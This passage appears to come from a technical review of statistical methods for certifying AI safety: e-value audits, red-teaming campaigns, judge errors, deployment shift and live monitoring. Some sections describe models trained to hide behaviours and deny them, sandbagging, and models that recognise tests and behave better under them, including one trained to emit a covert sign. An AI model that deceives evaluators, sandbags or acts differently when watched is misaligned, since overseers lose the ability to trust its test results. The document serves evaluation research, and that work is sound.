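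The second null hypothesis concerns the auditor. In each trial t, the auditor uses all earlier results to pick a subgroup S_t, then draws an input from it at random. The auditor's null hypothesis is that this strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m trials and stay on failing subgroups from then on:

- Null: for some τ ≤ m, V(S_t) < v for all t ≥ τ
- Alternative: for every τ ≤ m, V(S_t) ≥ v for some t ≥ τ

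The null is true exactly when every subgroup the auditor picks from trial m onward is failing. Rejecting the null means the model has passed this particular audit.

### Betting that a failure mode exists

The auditor tests the model's null by betting that the chosen subgroups score below the threshold. Write p(Y; γ) for the probability of a score Y when acceptable responses have probability γ. Zhou and colleagues give four versions of the bet:

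1. The likelihood ratio multiplies the wealth after each trial by p(Y; v − δ)/p(Y; v), where the auditor fixes the gap δ beforehand.
2. Universal inference replaces v − δ with an estimate from earlier trials, which must be below v. The auditor then bets both on which subgroup is weak and on how weak it is.
3. A changepoint version, based on the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure from quality control, divides the initial dollar among possible starting times. If E(j, t) is the wealth from a likelihood-ratio bet that starts at trial j, the total is Σⱼ wⱼ E(j, t), with weights wⱼ that the auditor sets beforehand and that add up to 1.
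4. The last version divides the dollar in the same way among universal-inference bets.

None of these formulas contains a selection probability. The model's null hypothesis covers all the subgroups at once, so if it is true, every subgroup the auditor could pick gives an acceptable response with probability at least v. The wealth then multiplies by at most 1 on average, however the auditor chose, which is the paper's central idea.

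With v = 0.85 and δ = 0.15, an unacceptable response doubles the wealth and an acceptable one multiplies it by 0.82. Average log wealth reaches ln 20 after about 19 trials on a subgroup where the model scores 60%. The wealth tends to shrink on a subgroup where the model scores 80%, even though that is below the threshold, because the bet was on a much lower score. Universal inference can adjust the bet here.

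The changepoint versions help an auditor who needs time to find the model's weak spot. If the first 50 trials go to subgroups where the model scores 95%, an ordinary $1 likelihood-ratio bet typically shrinks to about $0.0006. An auditor who set aside one cent for a bet starting at trial 51 still has that cent.

### Passing an audit

A model cannot pass before trial m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no test that is valid at every stopping time can do better than chance before then, meaning that its power is no higher than its error level:

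1. Suppose a test declares a pass before trial m with probability above α, for some sequence of subgroups that makes the auditor's null false.
2. Keep the same subgroups up to that moment, but let every subgroup from trial m onward be a failing one. The auditor's null is now true.
3. The results so far have the same probabilities as before, so the test still declares a pass with probability above α. This breaks its error guarantee.

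The auditor's bets therefore start at trial m. They use p(Y; v + δ′)/p(Y; v), or a universal-inference estimate above v, so that acceptable responses raise the wealth. With a threshold of 0.85, even the largest possible bet takes 19 acceptable responses in a row to bring the wealth to 20. With a threshold of 0.99 it takes 299, the same number as the exact test for a 1% harm limit.

Showing that a model fails can take far fewer trials. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and the auditor bets that 20% of responses in the chosen subgroups are harmful. Each harmful response multiplies the auditor's wealth by 20, and two harmful responses in 16 trials are enough to reject the null hypothesis that the model meets the threshold at the 5% level.

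The auditor can run both tests side by side and stop when either wealth reaches 1/α. The auditor doesn't need to divide the error level between them, because the two null hypotheses cannot both be true. An auditor can't settle on failing subgroups if there are none. But both hypotheses are false when a failure mode exists and the auditor doesn't settle on it. A pass is then correct about the audit but misleading about the model, which still has the failure mode.

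To rule this out, the auditor's strategy has to be asymptotically consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the average scores of the chosen subgroups converge to a value below v. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two null hypotheses then become exact opposites as m grows. One half of the proof needs no assumption, because an auditor who settles on failing subgroups has shown that they exist. For the other half, if a failure mode exists, a consistent strategy picks only failing subgroups from some trial onward, so the auditor's null is true once m is large enough.

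Zhou and colleagues argue that many strategies qualify as consistent, including random sampling combined with a good enough statistical model of where the errors are. But consistency describes an audit that never ends, so it does not give the value of m at which a pass becomes good evidence. Nobody can confirm from 300 trials that a human red team would eventually have found every weakness. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming overall robustness when the auditor is weak, and they leave measuring an auditor's strength to future work.

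### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested their methods on three datasets, with ε and α both at 5% and m = 40.

| | Science questions | Clinical notes | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 448 | 2,268 | 11,788 |
| Outcomes | Simulated | Real | Simulated |
| Threshold | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Most trials in one audit | 250 | 400 | 250 |
| Audits per method and setting | 100 | 40 | 40 |

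An automated auditor retrained a small group of neural networks after every result to predict where the model would fail. If the lowest 5% of predicted scores were below the threshold, it sampled from those items. Otherwise, it explored more widely.

In the science experiment, the simulated model was weak only in chemistry. Its accuracy there was 25–40% in the worst setting, 50–75% in the middle one and 60–77% in the mildest. The changepoint version of universal inference detected these failures most often. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance did much worse and often passed the failing model.

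In a fourth setting, the model had no failure mode, and no method reported one in any of its 100 audits. The 95% upper bound on each method's false alarm rate is therefore 3%, within the guaranteed limit of 5%.

According to the paper's abstract, audits can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. That is roughly the best case, since in the science experiment an "oracle" auditor given the locations of the failures in advance needed 15 to 25 observations. The figure also applies only to finding failures. With m = 40 and a threshold of 0.85, no model can pass before trial 58.

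The clinical experiment audited a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement was below the threshold in 11 of the 28 categories and only 58% in the worst. Among the learning auditors, the one using the changepoint version of universal inference again did best. It concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were, and the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84. The overall average doesn't show these failures, which is a good argument for this kind of audit.

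The simulations don't test whether an auditor could raise a false alarm by picking isolated questions that the model fails. The proof requires a random draw from a subgroup with a share of at least ε, but according to the appendix, the auditor in the science experiment picks the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy. A model can meet the threshold on every subgroup of that size and still fail on a few isolated questions, and an auditor who picks those could report a failure mode that doesn't exist. In the setting without failures, every question had at least an 85% chance of a correct answer, so this kind of false alarm could not occur.

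Red-teamers do much the same when they write the most promising attack they can think of. Zhou and colleagues advise auditors who generate their own inputs to say that the result applies to whatever their generator produces. A failure found this way is real, but it may affect a smaller share of actual use than ε.

### Choosing the audit's threshold late

Zhou and colleagues recommend setting v, ε and m from prior knowledge, such as a regulation. Auditors without such knowledge can try a range of values to see whether the conclusion holds. Zhou and colleagues did this by repeating the clinical experiment at 0.85. This sensitivity check does not entitle the auditor to report whichever threshold gives the best result.

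For the simple likelihood ratio, however, the argument that lets an auditor choose a harm limit after seeing the results also applies to the threshold v. Let v* be the score of the model's worst large subgroup. A claim that some subgroup scores below v is false only if v is at or below v*. With δ fixed, both of the factors that can multiply the wealth rise with v, so the wealth at any such v is no higher than at v*, where it is an e-process. An auditor can therefore report a failure at any threshold where the wealth reaches 20 and keep the 5% guarantee. Zhou and colleagues do not claim this property. The universal-inference versions would need a separate proof because their estimates also change with the threshold.

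The auditor has to fix the budget m before seeing the results. Suppose the model responds acceptably 80% of the time on every subgroup the auditor picks, so a pass at 0.85 would be false. A run of 250 trials has about a 50% chance of containing a streak of 19 acceptable responses. An auditor who can choose m afterwards can start the bets at the beginning of that streak and declare a pass.

### Counting campaigns

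An evaluator who wants to treat failed attacks as evidence of safety could also count a whole campaign as one trial, as Kaur argues for adaptive red-teaming. Under this definition, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

If each campaign counts as one trial, the harm rate is the probability that a campaign succeeds. Suppose three campaigns of 100 prompts each find nothing. The upper confidence bound is 63% if the evaluator counts the three campaigns as trials, but 0.99% if the evaluator counts the 300 prompts. Kaur calls counting prompts instead of campaigns the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the calculation in their own favour.

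Zhou and colleagues count individual prompts, which is compatible with Kaur's position. Their bets test whether a failing subgroup exists, so the prompts don't need to be independent. Kaur's unit applies when someone wants to know how likely the next campaign is to succeed.

Campaigns can still be efficient. Let r₁ be the probability that a campaign elicits harm from an unsafe model, and r₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. After n campaigns that elicit no harm, the odds that the model is acceptable are multiplied by [(1 − r₀)/(1 − r₁)]ⁿ. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. The rates below are illustrative.

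| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Failed campaigns | Evidence of safety | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 bits | 9 times |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 times |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 0 bits | None |

One failed campaign in the first row is stronger evidence than five in the second, although the attackers in both rows succeed equally often against unsafe models. A fixed benchmark that compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence as that one failed campaign.

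The factor of 9 is also an e-value, for an evaluator who bet on a 10% success rate against the hypothesis that campaigns succeed at least 90% of the time. Two failed campaigns give an e-value of 81, which is enough to reject that hypothesis at the 5% level, but this only certifies a success rate below 90%. Certifying a rate below 1% would take 299 failed campaigns.

### Why a failed campaign needs a positive control

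A red-teaming campaign may fail because the model is safe or because the attackers are weak. If the attackers would succeed against an unsafe model 10% of the time and against an acceptable one 5% of the time, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by only 1.06. Kaur asks for a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability, so that the evaluator can measure r₁, the attackers' success rate against an unsafe model. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost none publish the success rate.

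A few successes against the control are not enough to show that r₁ is high. If three campaigns out of three succeed, the 95% lower bound on r₁ is only 37%, and one failure against the real target then raises the odds by a factor of at most 1.6. Showing that r₁ is at least 90% at the same confidence level takes 29 successes out of 29.

In the larger *AuditBench* study, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. At these rates, even if the investigator never raised a false alarm, one run that found nothing would raise the odds that a model has no hidden behaviour by a factor of only 1.6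 or 2.4.

Averages over many behaviours can also mislead. With chat access, the investigator identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in 17 of 64. At the average success rate of 35.5%, the investigator would fail seven runs in a row less than 5% of the time. With a model that defers to users, it would do so about 12% of the time. The control should therefore have the same kind of flaw the campaign is looking for.

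All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, so it does not measure how often an investigator flags a model without one. Kaur considers this second rate, r₀, the harder one to estimate and suggests using an upper bound, which can understate the evidence but not overstate it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors working blind could tell models that hide their abilities from models that don't. In the first phase, the auditors missed one of the two models that hid their abilities and wrongly flagged all three of the others, though five models are too few to estimate either rate.

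Anthropic got better results when it used Bloom, its automated evaluation tool, to compare ordinary Claude models with versions instructed to show one of ten odd behaviours. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed version, so it was not a control free of that behaviour.

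A crude scorer can raise r₀ until we learn almost nothing from a campaign. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test system that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful request. It estimates that such scorers, which look for telltale phrases, wrongly flag about 30% of harmless responses. If those errors were independent, a campaign of ten prompts against a perfectly safe model would appear to succeed 97% of the time.

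The opposite mistake is to count an attack that never reached the model as a failed attack. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, separates unsuccessful attacks from runs with too little evidence to judge, because a timeout does not show that the agent resisted. Running the same set-up on a positive control can expose delivery failures, since attacks that never arrive will fail there too.

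Positive controls can make the measured r₁ too high. *your model organisms might be fried*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that existing models with planted flaws follow instructions less well than the models they came from, and sometimes repeat training data unprompted. If this damage makes the flaw easier to find, it will inflate the measurement. Kaur adds that r₁ will also be too high if the target model detects the test and behaves better during it than the control did.

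## Sampling, grading and deployment errors that e-values do not correct

An evaluator can fix the bet before testing, draw every prompt at random instead of adapting it to earlier results, and still certify unsafe models far more often than the error level allows. This can happen if the trials are not independent, the grader misses harm, real users send different prompts, or the model behaves better under test than in use or changes after release. E-values and exact tests both fail in these cases because they use the recorded count of harmful outputs without correcting for such problems.

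### Prompts built from the same template

Test prompts often come in families, such as ten paraphrases of one harmful request. A model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the others, so ten clean responses from one family are weaker evidence than ten clean responses to unrelated prompts.

The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same family. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives an effective sample size. In Kaur's example, families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9, so 300 prompts give about as much information as 158 independent ones. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4.

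Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variance and not the chance of a clean run. A more careful calculation draws each family's harm rate from a beta distribution. If the average harm rate is exactly 1% and the evaluator uses 30 families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, the chance of a clean run is 12.2%. It would be 4.9% for independent trials, and the effective sample size would put it at 20%. The bet that the model never produces harm still returns 20.4 after a clean run, so it averages about 2.5 and is no longer an e-value.

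The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on a benchmark that contains many versions of each grade-school maths template. For a small maths model, the correlation within templates was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, 95% confidence intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 51% of the time.

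On a benchmark of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, the typical correlation within a repository was about 0.04. Both figures are for correct answers, and harmful outputs may cluster more or less than either figure suggests. If the correlation were 0.74, 300 prompts in families of 10 would provide about as much information as 39 independent prompts.

Qiu repairs the intervals by estimating the correlation from a pilot, then widening each interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage on the maths benchmark to between 93% and 98% for single attempts. Resampling whole templates from the test itself reached only 85% coverage with 10 templates, too few to estimate how much templates differ. The pilot has to use different original questions from the test. In Qiu's first attempt, most of the pilot's questions reappeared in the held-out data as easier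 or harder versions.

This repair is less useful for rare harms. A pilot with two or three harmful outputs gives almost no information about how such outputs cluster. After a run with no harmful outputs, the standard interval has zero width, so widening it has no effect.

An evaluator who bets on whole families doesn't need to know the correlation. The evaluator draws families at random from the source, treats each as one trial, and uses the share of its outputs that are harmful as the score in the bet for graded scores. With families of equal size, the average share is the harm rate. The families are independent, so the wealth averages at most 1 for an unsafe model, however similar the responses within a family are. The same method works for several responses sampled from each prompt.

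The drawback is that a clean family raises the wealth no more than a single clean trial does. Certifying a 1% limit takes 299 clean families, or 2,990 prompts in families of 10. The extra prompts do limit the loss from a harmful output. With the largest permitted bet, one harmful output reduces the wealth by 9% in a family of 10, but to zero in a family of one. Still, if new families are easy to write, an evaluator who expects no harm should use one prompt from each.

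### Graders that miss harm

Suppose the grader is a language model judge that misses 30% of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one. The evaluator then measures a flagged rate of 0.7θ instead of the harm rate θ. After 300 outputs with none flagged, the upper bound of 0.99% applies to the flagged rate, and the bound on the harm rate is 0.99% / 0.7, or about 1.4%. A model with a harm rate of 1% passes 12% of the time, compared with 4.9% if the judge missed nothing. If the evaluator knows that the judge catches exactly 70% of harms, they can correct for the misses by testing the flagged rate against a limit of 0.7%, which takes 427 trials with no flags instead of 299.

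Real judges also flag harmless outputs, and nobody knows their error rates exactly. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a test that allows for both problems. The test uses the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful outputs the judge flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless outputs it flags.

1. People label a small sample of the model's outputs, and the judge labels the same ones. Comparing the labels gives estimates of the TPR and FPR.
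2. The evaluator converts the harm limit p0 into a limit on the flagged rate, p′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p0. For example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% flags 30% of the outputs of a model at a 25% limit.
3. The judge alone grades a second, much larger sample.
4. The evaluator certifies the model if the flagged share of the large sample is below p′ by at least a safety margin.

At the 5% error level, the margin is

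1.645 × √[p′(1 − p′)/N + p0² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − p0)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

where N is the size of the large sample, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the human-labelled one. The first term allows for luck in the large sample. The other two allow for errors in the estimated TPR and FPR, so the test becomes stricter when there are few human labels.

Feng and colleagues' theorem bounds the risk of false certification by 5% plus an approximation term, although they describe the error control as guaranteed in finite samples. The approximation term shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes, including n₁. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and a chatbot's answers, the risk stayed within about 5%.

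The loss of power is large. One of their simulations uses a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. With the judge from step 2, and 25 of the 100 human-labelled outputs harmful, by the formula a model with a true failure rate of about 18.8% has an even chance of passing. If the evaluator knew the TPR and FPR exactly, a model with a rate of 24.1% would have the same chance. With the 100 human labels and no judge, the figure is 17.9%, so the 10,000 judge labels hardly help. Feng and colleagues call the shortfall from the ideal case the "oracle gap". They found that prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to correct the judge's average without modelling its two error rates, usually had more power than their test but did not close the gap.

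Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which adding a judge beats using the human labels alone, and it is very hard to meet at low limits. For a 25% limit and a true rate of 20%, a judge with a TPR of 90% can have an FPR of up to about 11%. For a 1% limit and a true rate of 0.5%, the FPR has to be below about 0.2%. A random sample of 100 outputs from a model with that true rate would usually contain no harmful output, so the TPR could not be estimated from it. They acknowledge that their approximations may fail for rare events and suggest exact bounds instead.

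An evaluator can have people recheck every output the judge flags, which removes the false positives and takes little work when harm is rare. To measure the misses, the evaluator collects 100 outputs already known to be harmful and finds that the judge flags 70. The evaluator then splits the 5% error level equally between an exact lower bound on the true positive rate (TPR), which is 60%, and an exact upper bound on the flagged rate, which is 1.22% after 300 clean trials. Dividing 1.22% by 0.6 gives an upper bound of about 2.0% on the harm rate. An evaluator who prefers e-values can bet against a flagged rate of 0.6% instead of 1%, but has to fix the share of error reserved for the TPR in advance. Both methods assume that the judge is as likely to flag the model's own harmful outputs as the collected examples.

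Adding judges helps less than one would expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on classifying how pairs of sentences relate. The judges' errors were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent judges. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The design effect formula applies here too, with ratings in place of prompts. If the correlation between ratings is ρ, the effective number of ratings can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand ratings are worth less than two independent ones.

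An evaluator can also choose the judge after seeing results. Feng and colleagues advise choosing it on separate data, because picking the judge that looks best on the calibration sample makes its estimated error rates too favourable.

### From test prompts to real use

A certificate bounds the harm rate for prompts from the stated test source. Kaur proves that it places no limit on the rate in deployment without an assumption linking the test source to deployment. For example, a model might misbehave only on requests in one language. If the test source contains almost none of these requests and users send little else, the test will probably show no harm while nearly every real conversation is harmful.

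A simple linking assumption is that 2% of real requests are of a kind that the test source never includes, and the other 98% follow the same distribution as the test. In the worst case, all of the unfamiliar requests lead to harm, so a test bound of 0.99% becomes 0.98 × 0.99% + 2%, or 2.97%. Alternatively, an evaluator might assume that no kind of request is more than five times as common in use as in the test. The deployment rate is then at most five times the test rate, and the bound becomes 4.95%. The evaluator can use either assumption in the calculation, but needs separate evidence that it holds.

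Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of word overlap, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. A neural measure of meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. On other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either represents real use.

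These figures show a gap between the benchmarks and ordinary use, as expected for prompts written to provoke harm. Kaur stresses that the comparison does not show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. A similarity score also doesn't measure how much the harm rate differs, which a linking assumption requires.

Williams and colleagues measured that difference directly by replaying real conversations with a new model before its release to forecast how often it would misbehave. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately hard prompts on the categories where both methods applied. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

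The replay's largest error, for a misbehaviour called calculator hacking, was enough to reverse a certificate. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The model would have appeared to meet a limit of 10 per 100,000 before release, but its real rate was more than three times that. The error came mostly from differences between the replay's technical environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. An evaluator who samples real prompts therefore still has to reproduce the tools and settings around the model.

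OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't get the private conversations this method needs. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection, WildChat, as a substitute, and the forecasts were weaker but still informative.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Evaluators also use test results to argue that one model is safer than another, often by comparing attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), such a comparison is valid if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and estimate them accurately.

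A comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 fails the first condition. The published success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first attack drew 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the second drew only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests, with no attack added, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was harmful. The best of 17 attacks in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

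The number of attempts matters just as much for a certificate. With a bound of 0.99% per response, someone who sends the same request 50 times could still have a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Two certificates with the same limit are not comparable if one counts single responses and the other counts requests with many attempts.

The second condition can fail because of the prompts or the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from an earlier study. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the company's policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A high "success" rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

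They also show how a judge can make equally safe models appear to differ in safety. In their example, attacks succeed half of the time against both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This can happen in practice, as researchers had reported that judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's ways of refusing requests as compliance, and rarely made that mistake with other models. An evaluator who reuses a judge's TPR and FPR from an earlier model could therefore shift the harm limit by the wrong amount.

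### Models that recognise a test

Testing on a perfect copy of real traffic still underestimates the harm rate if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Suppose a model produces harm in 3% of real conversations, detects the test in 80% of trials, and never produces harm in those trials. Its harm rate under test is 0.6%. It has a 16% chance of completing 300 trials without harm, and with 10,000 trials it has a more than 99% chance of passing the exact test for a 1% limit. More testing makes the model more likely to be certified as below 1%, which is correct only for its behaviour under test.

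No statistic can correct this. P-values, e-values and Bayesian probabilities are all calculated from the graded transcripts, and this model's transcripts contain harm exactly as often as those of a model with a real harm rate of 0.6%. The bets are fair, but they concern the harm rate in the graded transcripts rather than the model's real harm rate.

There is good evidence that models recognise tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Given a random test prompt and a random ordinary one, the probe at each model's best layer picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the probe's score hardly predicted which responses contained one.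 They also cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. An evaluator who looked only at unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness of testing was falling. The trend in these mentions also varies between models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 puts such awareness into words significantly more often than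 its predecessors.

Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether researchers could detect a model's unspoken recognition of a test from its activations. They trained an open-weight model to print a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried ten probes and two other families of methods for reading activations, without fitting any of them to the sign's new meaning. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

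The sign itself appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%. This suggests that the model was reacting to exam-like wording, and that plain harmful requests may contain fewer cues that it is being tested. However, this was one specially trained model, and others may use different cues.

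It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. By contrast, Donnelly and colleagues cite work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements of such awareness had at most a small effect on the answers. The 3% and 0% in the example above therefore illustrate what could go wrong and are not estimates for any current model.

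If an evaluator knew that a model recognised at most 80% of tests and behaved normally in the rest, they could apply the same correction as for a judge that misses 80% of harms. They would divide the bound of 0.99% by 0.2 to get 4.95%. But nobody can yet reliably measure the share of tests a model recognises. The 45.5% figure for Opus 4.6 is not reliable enough to use, because asking a model whether it was tested may suggest the idea to it.

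Making tests harder to recognise is more practical. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations, the estimated rate of test recognition was close to that in real traffic and far below that in traditional evaluations. This is a good reason to prefer replayed conversations for a certificate, although the available measures probably miss some recognition.

### Changes after release

A certificate describes the system that the evaluator tested. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists what can change later, including users' prompts, the model, its search and other tools, and its rules for refusing requests. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more while one model was deployed than it changed when a new model replaced it, though updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this variation.

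The developer can watch for such changes by auditing a random sample of live outputs and betting in the opposite direction, that the harm rate has risen above the limit. With a 1% limit and a bet on 3%, each harmful output triples the wealth and each clean one lowers it by 2%. If the rate is 3%, average log wealth reaches ln 20 after about 230 audited outputs. If the developer raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5% as long as the rate stays at or below the limit.

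A single running bet is poor at detecting a rise in the harm rate of a system that starts out safe, because it has lost almost all its wealth by the time the rate rises. The changepoint bets that Zhou and colleagues use for audits avoid this problem. One cent held back for a bet that starts when the rate rises to 3% is enough to raise the alarm after about 580 audited outputs.

The auditor has to know which live outputs were harmful, and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* shows why this matters. It studies systems that withhold an answer when their confidence is below a threshold, to keep the error rate among released answers at or below 10%. The tasks were information extraction and question answering, not harm avoidance. When the threshold was set on one dataset and the system then ran on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold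 during use also failed in 14 of 16 cases, at all seven adjustment speeds tried.

A monitor that kept a running statistical bound and withheld any answer it could not certify exceeded the target in none of the 16 cases. It had two advantages that a developer may lack. First, it received the correct answer to every question, including questions where the system's answer was withheld. The paper proves that a method that receives outcomes only for released answers cannot guarantee the target under arbitrary change unless it releases nothing, because the first release after a change may be wrong. Second, the monitor was free to withhold answers. Between 40% and 84% of the systems' answers on the new datasets were wrong, so meeting a 10% target requires withholding at least 33% of answers in the easiest case and 82% in the hardest.

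Having people label every output would be too expensive for most deployed systems. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many from a language model. In a question-answering experiment, combining them shortened the average time to an alarm and kept false alarms below the 15% target. More accurate labelling models gave tighter bounds.

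Other monitors try to stop individual harmful conversations as they happen. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that raises an alarm when a separate safety model's score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold using labelled conversations so that only a chosen share of safe ones trigger an alarm. They compare this monitor with ones based on e-processes, using the same scores.

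On conversations between red-teamers and a language model, every monitor kept false alarms within the target. One e-process monitor caught more of the harmful conversations than any other monitor, but the simple threshold raised alarms earlier. In a test on maths problems, another e-process monitor exceeded its 5% and 10% false-alarm targets for one model. The e-process monitors estimate the probabilities used in their bets from calibration data, which may explain why the usual guarantee failed.

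The quality of the safety model mattered more than the choice of statistic. With a general-purpose safety model, the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful red-team conversations. On another dataset, where the safety model had been trained for the task, they caught nearly all of the harmful cases. Schirmer and colleagues also assume that the labelled conversations come from the same distribution as those in deployment. A change in what users ask would break this assumption, and it can raise the harm rate and weaken the monitor at the same time.
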